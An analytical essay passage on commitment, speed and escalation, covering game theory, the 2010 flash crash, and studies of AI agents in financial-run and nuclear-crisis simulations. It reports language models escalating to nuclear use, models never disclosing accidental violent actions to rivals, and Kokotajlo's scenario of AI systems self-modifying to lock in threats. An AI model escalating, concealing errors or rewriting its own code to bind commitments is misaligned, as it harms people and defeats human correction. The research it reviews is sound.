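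But a trial helps only if the fault shows up during it. Knight installed its new code in stages, starting on 27 July, but the orders that triggered the fault belonged to a scheme that didn't begin until 1 August, so the earlier stages presumably gave no sign of trouble.

Neither failure proves that fast updates do more harm than good. CrowdStrike said it had gone a decade without such an incident. If it had released ten updates a day in that time, the $5.4 billion loss would work out at about $150,000 per update. Sending updates to everyone at once could still be worthwhile if each one prevented, on average, at least that much more damage than a staged release would. The company probably sent fewer updates in its early years, which would raise the figure. Nobody at the hearing estimated how many attacks an hour's delay would let through.

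### Throwing out the steering wheel

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses face. The entries are the payoffs to one driver:

| | The rival swerves | The rival drives on |
|---|---|---|
| This driver swerves | 0 | −1 |
| This driver drives on | 1 | −10 |

If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window and his rival sees it, she can only choose between swerving, for a payoff of −1, and crashing, for −10. She swerves, and he gets 1. If she knows he has a spare wheel, throwing the first one away achieves nothing. Being able to undo a move easily made acting early safer in the previous examples, but here it would remove the reason for acting first.

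A commitment is a move that its maker can't take back and that can change what others choose if they see it. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit Schelling with pointing out that the commitment must be irreversible and that the rival must reliably learn about it. So a government that wants to deter a rival may want the answer to Phua's question, whether it can reverse its response, to be no. Automated nuclear threats rely on the same logic.

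A commitment that the rival misses can be disastrous. Suppose the rival drives on half the time if she hasn't seen the wheel go. If the probability that she sees it is v, throwing it out is worth

v × 1 + (1 − v) × (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10) = 5.5v − 4.5

If the driver swerves, his expected payoff is −0.5, assuming the other driver still drives on half the time. So throwing out the steering wheel is better only if she has at least a 73% chance of seeing him do it.

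A driver who throws out his steering wheel benefits from committing faster only if his rival has time to react. If she needs three seconds to notice the missing wheel and understand what it means, he must throw it out at least three seconds before her last chance to swerve. Software that lets him commit faster does not shorten the time she needs.

### A commitment seen through noise

Even a very small chance of misreading a commitment may undermine it. In Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, the first mover's advantage disappears when there is slight noise in what the second mover observes. His example has a leader and a follower with two choices each. One can picture them as firms deciding how large a factory to build. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's:

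| | Follower builds small | Follower builds medium |
|---|---|---|
| Leader builds large | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader builds medium | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If they choose at the same time, the leader builds medium, because that earns it 1 more than building large, whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and builds medium too, so each gets 4. If the leader builds first and the follower sees the factory's size perfectly, the leader builds large. The follower then does better with a small factory, so the leader gets 5 by committing to a size it would not choose if both moved at once.

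Now suppose the follower receives a report about the leader's factory that is right 99% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will build large, it will treat a report of a medium factory as a mistake and build small anyway. But then the leader can earn 6 instead of 5 by building medium, so the follower can't count on the leader always building large.

If the follower is certain that the leader will build medium, it ignores any report of a large factory. The leader then gets 4 from a medium factory and 3 from a large one, so it builds medium. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing only its own plan. It is the only equilibrium in which neither side chooses at random, even if reports are right 99.9999% of the time.

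Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. If the leader occasionally builds a medium factory, a report of one could be true, so the follower has a reason to take it seriously.

Let ε be the chance of a wrong report. In one equilibrium, the leader builds large with probability 1 − ε. After a report of a large factory, the follower always builds small. After a report of a medium one, it thinks the two possibilities equally likely, because a medium factory is as rare as a wrong report. It is then indifferent between its choices, and it builds small with probability

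(1 − 4ε) / (2 − 4ε)

This is just often enough that the leader doesn't gain from building medium more often. These formulas, which Huck and Müller give for a similar game, also hold for Bagwell's payoffs.

| Chance of a wrong report | Leader builds large | Follower builds small despite a report of medium | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 49% | 4.99 |
| 10% | 90% | 37.5% | 4.88 |
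| 25% | 75% | 0% | 4.50 |

So a little noise reduces the leader's payoff only slightly in this equilibrium. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, calculated that this equilibrium exists in Bagwell's game as long as reports are right at least 75% of the time. If they are right more than 50% but less than 75% of the time, only the equilibrium in which both build medium remains.

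When reports are accurate, the game has three equilibria: Bagwell's, the one in the table, and one in which the leader rarely builds large. In the last, the leader gets about 4.01 with 1% noise. The payoffs alone don't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how players choose between equilibria selects the one in which the leader usually commits.

Bagwell's argument depends on the follower being almost certain of the leader's move beforehand. Suppose the follower instead thinks there is a 90% chance that the leader built a large factory. After a 99% reliable report of a medium one, the follower lowers that chance to about 8% and builds a medium factory. The leader therefore can't secretly build a medium factory and still expect the follower to build a small one.

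Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on students at Humboldt University in Berlin, who played a similar game for money. Each of three groups had 20 leaders, who met a new follower in each of five rounds.

| Chance of a wrong report | Leaders who committed in round 1 | Leaders who committed in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

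At first, leaders who faced more noise were less likely to commit, which seemed to support Bagwell. But with experience, most of them committed. In the group without noise, some leaders changed their choice for no obvious reason, and Huck and Müller suspected they were bored. The published version of *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, which reports on four versions of the game, also finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

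This is reassuring for a leader who faces similar situations many times, such as a firm in a stable market. Governments seldom get to practice the same crisis five times, so the first round may better predict their behavior. In that round, only 7 of the 20 leaders committed when reports were wrong 10% of the time.

A follower may also fail to observe the leader's move because looking costs money. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of looking makes the equilibrium payoffs the same as if the follower couldn't see the move. A follower who is sure what the leader will do doesn't pay to look, and the leader then has no reason to stick to the costly choice. A leader who wants others to believe its commitment may therefore have to make it easy to inspect, for example by inviting observers at its own expense.

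### Racing to commit

If the first to make a visible commitment wins, everyone has a reason to hurry. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) applies this to future AI systems that choose actions only by their expected consequences. He calls such agents bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who might give in and yield to threats they believe. An agent that commits early can therefore control what others do later.

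"Early" here refers to what each agent knows rather than to clock time. If an agent commits at noon without knowing that its rival committed at nine, it hasn't adapted to that commitment, so the two commitments can still conflict.

An invented example shows how costly the race can be. Two agents have to divide 100. Each can think about what would be fair or commit at once to taking 80. The entries are the payoffs to one agent:

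| | The rival thinks | The rival commits |
|---|---|---|
| This agent thinks | 50 | 20 |
| This agent commits | 80 | 0 |

If both think, each gets 50, but either would do better by committing while the other thinks. If both commit, their claims add up to 160 and neither gets anything. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each commits with probability 60%. Both commit 36% of the time, and each gets 32 on average, 18 less than if both had thought.

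Faster thinking doesn't change these numbers if both agents speed up equally. If only one speeds up, it may be able to commit and show its rival that it has committed before the rival does the same. It then gets 80 and the rival gets 20, without a collision.

Agents can also come into conflict when each is only trying to protect itself. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies but define a fair share differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have received.

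Suppose A and B are dividing 100 hours of computing time. Each hour is worth 1 to either of them, and B can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each 50 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A two thirds of its maximum of 100 and B two thirds of its maximum of 50, or about 67 and 33 hours. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their claims add up to about 117 hours. Each regards the other as a bully, and both carry out their punishments. More thought before committing might have revealed the disagreement while they could still settle it.

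### Objections and remedies

Kokotajlo argues that intelligence may not prevent this, because the advantage of being early pushes agents to commit before they are wise enough to foresee the problem and make a better commitment. He hopes that an agent gullible enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for many other bad arguments and so be harmless, but he doesn't think anyone should count on it.

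Devastating threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, which is somewhat reassuring. Someone who gives in to one bully may attract others, so a reputation for standing firm is valuable. Kokotajlo expects this protection to be weaker among advanced AI systems. People find it hard to make lifelong commitments, but an AI system might make one by altering its own code. Such systems might also be harder to retaliate against.

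That argument depends on others being able to read the altered code and trust what they find. If they can't, a commitment is less likely to make them yield, and agents have less reason to race. But agents that commit anyway are more likely to clash, because neither can verify that the other has committed. Kokotajlo presents his claims as vague and weakly held, and he gives no formal model or estimate of how likely such races are.

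One remedy is a mandatory delay before any commitment becomes binding. Both agents could announce that they will take 80, discover the conflict and withdraw. At the end of the delay, each could withdraw on the condition that the other does too. This restores some of the option value of waiting without ruling out commitments. But each agent would still like the other to withdraw first, so the delay can start a new race over who holds out longer. The delay also protects only agents that adopt the rule before they make any binding commitment, and an agent that expects to win the race has little reason to adopt it.

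Agents could also refuse unfair offers only some of the time. In the computing example, B thinks A deserves 50 hours, but A demands about 67. If B accepts with a probability just under 75%, A can expect slightly less than 50 hours and gains nothing by demanding more. If A has already committed to its demand, the two still reach a deal almost three quarters of the time, whereas they never would if both had committed rigidly. The drawback is that B sometimes gives in to what it considers bullying, and both get nothing when it refuses. The policy also deters A only if A considers B's likely response before committing, which an agent in a hurry may not do.

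A third possibility is a commitment with an exit, which binds its maker unless evidence shows that it rests on a mistake. A promise to retaliate could include the American rule that two different kinds of source must confirm a missile attack. But a rival may try to fake the evidence that triggers the exit. The exit is safest when it depends on facts that both sides can check and neither can easily alter, such as whether a missile has landed.

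## How fast players react to one another: the evidence

When automated systems react to one another, each response becomes a signal to the others, and hundreds of moves can follow the first before a person has looked at it. Researchers have studied this in a real market crash and in games where AI agents play investors or national leaders. The crash is better evidence about speed, because most of the games vary who makes the decisions but not how fast they make them.

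### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The American flash crash, from which the flash-war argument takes its name, lasted less than half an hour. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures trading. Share prices had already fallen that day because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, an investment company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 index.

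The company set its program to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling, and fast traders are among the buyers |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fast traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them |
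| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but end up with only about 200 more than before |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes |

In the four and a half minutes before the pause, the E-mini price fell by more than 5%. Fast traders were buying contracts and quickly reselling them, often to one another. This raised trading volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. The program used trading volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb, so it sold faster as volume rose.

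A rough calculation shows how strong this loop can be. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute. If nobody resells the contracts the program sells, its sales settle at about 990 a minute. If each of those contracts changes hands another five times, its sales settle at about 1,960 a minute. With ten extra trades per contract, its sales would head towards 90,000 a minute, and with eleven they would grow without limit. Fast reselling matters because the extra trades take place while the program is still selling.

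Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. The most active fast traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. They normally hold few contracts and sell them again soon, which works when other buyers soon follow, but on 6 May there weren't enough of those buyers. In an earlier draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the fast traders had not triggered the crash but had made the price swings worse.

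A trader may also have been sending false signals. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who worked in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year, but how much he contributed to the crash remains disputed.

### Who lost money

The company that moved first by starting the sale was one of the losers. It sold nearly half of its contracts while the price was falling, and each 1% off its average selling price cost it about $41 million. Nobody had to outwit the company for this to happen, because its own program responded to other traders' responses and had no instruction to stop when the price dropped.

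Many of the other losers had also made their decision beforehand, by placing stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically if its price falls to a set level. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said that individual investors' stop-loss orders for more than $2 billion of shares were triggered in that half hour. She calculated that these investors lost more than $200 million if they sold at an average of 10% below the day's closing price.

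Some shares briefly traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% above or below the share's price at 2:40. If a share stood at $40 at 2:40, the exchanges cancelled a sale at $15 but let a sale at $17 stand, so the investor who had sold at the lower price ended up better off.

Buyers could also lose money under the rule. A trader who bought that share at $15 and resold it at $30 expected to make $15. But the exchanges cancelled only the purchase, so she had sold a share she didn't own and had to buy one at about $40, losing $10. Traders who foresaw this had good reason not to buy, although the market badly needed buyers.

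### What a five-second pause changed

The pause is the crash's best evidence about speed because it changed only the timing of trades. The investment company still had contracts to sell, and no new information about the economy had arrived. Yet more buyers appeared during the five seconds, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. Batch auctions would build much shorter pauses of this kind into normal trading.

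One pause is weak evidence, since the price might have turned anyway. Other pauses that afternoon did harm. Many firms' systems automatically stopped trading individual shares when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data were right. The firms were protecting themselves, but their withdrawal removed buyers while sell orders kept arriving, which is how some shares fell to a penny. The exchange's pause avoided this imbalance because it stopped buyers and sellers together.

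Speed was only part of the cause. If the program had had a minimum price, it would have stopped selling during the fall, however quickly everyone else reacted. Smaller crashes of this type have happened too. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2013 Johnson and colleagues catalogued dozens of "ultrafast mini-crashes" in which trading programs quickly passed holdings to one another.

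### Investors made of software

Anand and colleagues' own subject is what happens when AI agents decide whether to withdraw money from a fund. In their game, which they describe in a preliminary draft, a fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can withdraw early. Anyone who withdraws gets 1. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay them, and the loss falls on those who stay. If n investors withdraw, each of the others receives on average

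2θ × (50 − n × (1 + λ)) / (50 − n)

where θ is the strength of the economy, from 0 to 1, and λ measures how costly it is to sell the assets in a hurry. With λ = 0.25, the fund must sell assets worth 1.25 for every 1 it pays out. An investor should then stay if θ is above 0.5 and nobody else withdraws. If 20 others withdraw, θ must be above 0.6, and if all 29 others do, it must be above 0.76. Everyone is better off if all of them stay whenever θ is above 0.5, so a run at any higher value is needless.

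The first group of agents used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program tries each action, keeps a running average of its earnings from each, and increasingly picks the one that has earned more. Thirty programs played the game 500,000 times, and Anand and colleagues repeated the process 25 times. With a fund that owned shares, the programs learned to withdraw when θ was below about 0.56, which caused some needless runs.

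The programs withdrew far more often from a fund that owned bonds. The two funds pay the same on average, but the bond fund pays either the full amount or nothing. The programs learned to withdraw even where staying was the better choice whatever the others did, and some still withdrew when θ was between 0.8 and 0.9. A program playing alone also withdrew too often from the bond fund. So most of the extra withdrawals came from how the programs learned from an occasional payoff of zero, not from how they reacted to one another.

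The second group consisted of two small language models from OpenAI, 4o-mini and o3-mini, which received the rules in words. The type of fund did not affect their behavior. When selling assets cost little (λ = 0.05), o3-mini withdrew only if θ was below about 0.51, which is almost ideal. When selling cost more (λ = 0.35), mass withdrawals began when θ was below about 0.60, and some agents without a memory of earlier rounds still withdrew at values up to about 0.85.

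One kind of AI caused many needless runs and the other caused few. Neither result shows whether AI would make runs more common than they are now, because Anand and colleagues compared the agents with a theoretical ideal rather than with people.

The game also can't show how speed affects the outcome. All the investors choose at the same moment, and anyone who withdraws gets 1 no matter how many others withdraw, so there is no reward for being first. No agent in the game was faster than another, although Anand and colleagues warn in their conclusion about agents that coordinate "at superhuman speed".

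### Speculators who learn to attack a currency

Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, studied a related game in which Q-learning programs play speculators who decide whether to attack a currency. An attack is profitable only if enough of them join in. Yang ran 1,000 sessions of each version of the game and compared the results with economic theory and with earlier laboratory experiments with people.

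When the speculators' private information was poor, the programs attacked more often than people did but less often than theory predicts. People became cautious when they knew little, while the programs seem to have overestimated how likely the others were to attack. When the information was accurate, the programs sometimes attacked more than theory predicts, which lost them money on average. They could also learn to attack in response to news unrelated to the economy.

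In this game, therefore, AI made crises more likely mainly when nobody knew much about the currency's true value. But the human results come from other researchers' experiments, and people in a laboratory play a few dozen rounds, not hundreds of thousands.

Yang did change one setting that looks like speed. The learning rate, α, determines how much a program's latest payoff counts:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest payoff

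Programs with a lower learning rate (α) attacked more, perhaps partly because a single loss was less likely to stop them from attacking again. Suppose a program estimates that an attack is worth 2 and then loses 4 on one. With α = 0.1, its estimate falls to 1.4, so it attacks again. With α = 0.5, its estimate falls to −1, so it stops, because staying out is worth 0. It then rarely finds out that later attacks would have brought a gain.

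Slow learning made these agents more aggressive, the opposite of what the argument that speed is dangerous might suggest. But the learning rate controls how an agent changes over thousands of games and has no effect on how soon it can respond to a move within a game.

### Early crisis simulations

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, reports a RAND wargame that tested the military version of the argument. Players represented the United States, China and their neighbours in a future crisis where both sides had large numbers of autonomous weapons. Wong and colleagues concluded that the speed of these systems led to unintended escalation. However, they ran no second game with slower weapons, so they could not tell how the same players would have behaved with more time. The players also had to imagine what their machines would do.

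Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented countries. According to a summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated early on, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions remained more common than violent ones. The experiment examined the models' choices rather than their speed, and those models are now long out of date.

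### Payne's nuclear tournament

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate simulation, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

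Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95% of the games, and at least one side did so in every game. In 95% of the games, at least one side also used tactical nuclear weapons, which meant striking a military target without starting an all-out war. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the rival stepped down a level only 25% of the time. Much of the risk of escalating therefore came from the rival's response.

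Nine of the games had no stated deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. A side could win early by building a large enough lead in territory. Otherwise, the side with more territory at the deadline won. Payne scored actions on a scale where 450 is a tactical nuclear strike and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
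| GPT-5.2: games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2: games won against other models | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2: average action | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: average action | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash: average action | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2's behavior changed much. In one game over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and reasoned that it would have no later chance to recover, so it launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Its rivals had learned from earlier turns to expect restraint. In another game, Claude was close to victory one turn before the deadline and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won.

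Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. The games with a deadline often included other reasons to escalate. In one, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. In another, they were told that defeat meant the destruction of their government and that they must consider all options. The games without a deadline were about alliances and rising powers. Payne also mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when no deadline was enforced. Those rounds would be a fairer comparison, but he doesn't say how many there were.

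A deadline is also different from speed. GPT-5.2 had as long to think on the last turn as on the first, but by then it had no later turns in which waiting could help. A leader can face the same problem with a month to decide, while one who must answer within seconds may still have many more chances to act.

The games also don't show whether moving first is an advantage. The side in the role of aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models, which Payne describes as a modest first-mover advantage. But both sides chose their actions at the same time in every turn, so the aggressor didn't move first. And if each side were equally likely to win, the aggressor would still win at least 10 of 18 games about 41% of the time.

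The accidents in the games are more useful evidence. In 18 of the 21 games, the simulation replaced at least one chosen action with a more violent one. Only the side whose action was replaced was told it was an accident. It could have disclosed this, but no model ever did, and the rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. Both sides had later turns in which to clear up the mistake, so extra time alone didn't prevent a misreading.

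### Later tests with other models

Newer models have since replaced the three in the tournament, and the closest follow-up studies address different questions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2. In 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike between 8% and 23% of the time. This is far less often than in Payne's games, but each answer was a single decision. A model with a 15% chance of choosing a nuclear option on each turn would do so at least once in ten independent turns about 80% of the time, so the two results may be closer than they look.

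Jensen and colleagues also added sentences to some scenarios saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. This made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often, even though the time available stayed the same. This supports the suspicion that the wording of Payne's scenarios explains some of what he found. The models were also inconsistent. When asked the same escalation question five times, they gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. A difference between two small sets of games could therefore easily be due to chance.

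In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested the effect of a deadline more cleanly. Two agents repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. He ran 80 games of each version, using four models, and changed one thing at a time.

| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, length unknown | 65% |
| Three agents, length unknown | 81.3% |
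| Two agents who know that the game lasts 10 periods | 100% |
| Two agents who can send messages, length unknown | 42.5% |

All the games lasted at most 10 periods, so the third version differed only in that the agents knew the limit. Attacking is the better choice in a known last period because there is no later cooperation to lose. Each agent can foresee this, so restraint is also pointless in the ninth period, and so on back to the first. The known deadline made war certain, but war came later, after 1.7 peaceful periods on average, compared with 0.02 when the length was unknown.

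This game also differs from the strike-or-wait game. In Chupilkin's version an agent does best by attacking a peaceful rival, so F, the loss from a needless strike, is negative, and an agent has reason to attack even if it isn't afraid. The first attack also ends the game, so nobody ever responds to one. The result for messages may matter more for the debate about speed, because rivals might lose whatever protection talking gives if fast weapons left them no time to talk.

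Telling a model to hurry does not work as well as giving it less time. *GPTNT* (2026) tested pairs of agents that had to defuse an imaginary bomb against a real clock. The agents often misread the clock, and some said they needed to move fast, but their behaviour didn't noticeably change.

### How to separate speed from the decision-maker

Most of these studies compare one kind of decision-maker with another, or one story with another. Suppose an experiment with both people and models found the following shares of false alarms that led to war:

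| | Slow replies | Fast replies |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 25% |
| Models | 30% | 45% |

In this invented example, slow people and fast models differ by 35 percentage points. Speed accounts for 15 of those points, and the change from people to models accounts for the other 20. A researcher who compared only these two groups might attribute the whole difference to speed. Only an experiment that tests both people and models at both speeds can separate the two effects.

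Such an experiment would need the same story, payoffs and information in every condition. Touchent took a similar approach to studying language in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). Nine models received the same history of nine rounds and chose only the tenth move, so any difference between versions of the prompt came from its language. A test of speed could use the same false alarm throughout and change only how long each side must wait before it sees and answers the other's move. The players would have to move in turn, because if they moved simultaneously neither would move first.

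The correction to a false alarm should arrive at the same time however fast the two sides reply. Suppose the alarm comes at minute 0, the correction comes at minute 5, and each decision in between carries a 5% chance of a strike. If the two sides together make one decision a minute, they make five decisions, and the chance of a strike is 23%. If they make one every ten seconds, they make 30, and the chance rises to 79%.

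But that version mixes two effects, because fast players also make more decisions. A second version should fix the number of decisions at five and vary only the time between them. If war is still more common among the fast players, the cause is too little time to think or learn the truth. If it isn't, the danger comes from having more chances to make a mistake, and a rule that limits how often a system may act could be enough.

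The researchers should also speed up one side in some games and both sides in others. They should record the first mover's losses as well as how often war breaks out, because a faster side might start more wars and still lose less in each.

An experiment would need about 160 games in each cell to reliably detect a difference between 30% and 45%. That is easy with language models, since Chupilkin ran 320 games in total. It is much harder with people, because two cells of two-player games would take 640 participants, and none of them could reply in a fraction of a second. Starting with models alone would be cheaper, but it would show only whether speed makes these models more likely to go to war, not whether it does the same to a government.
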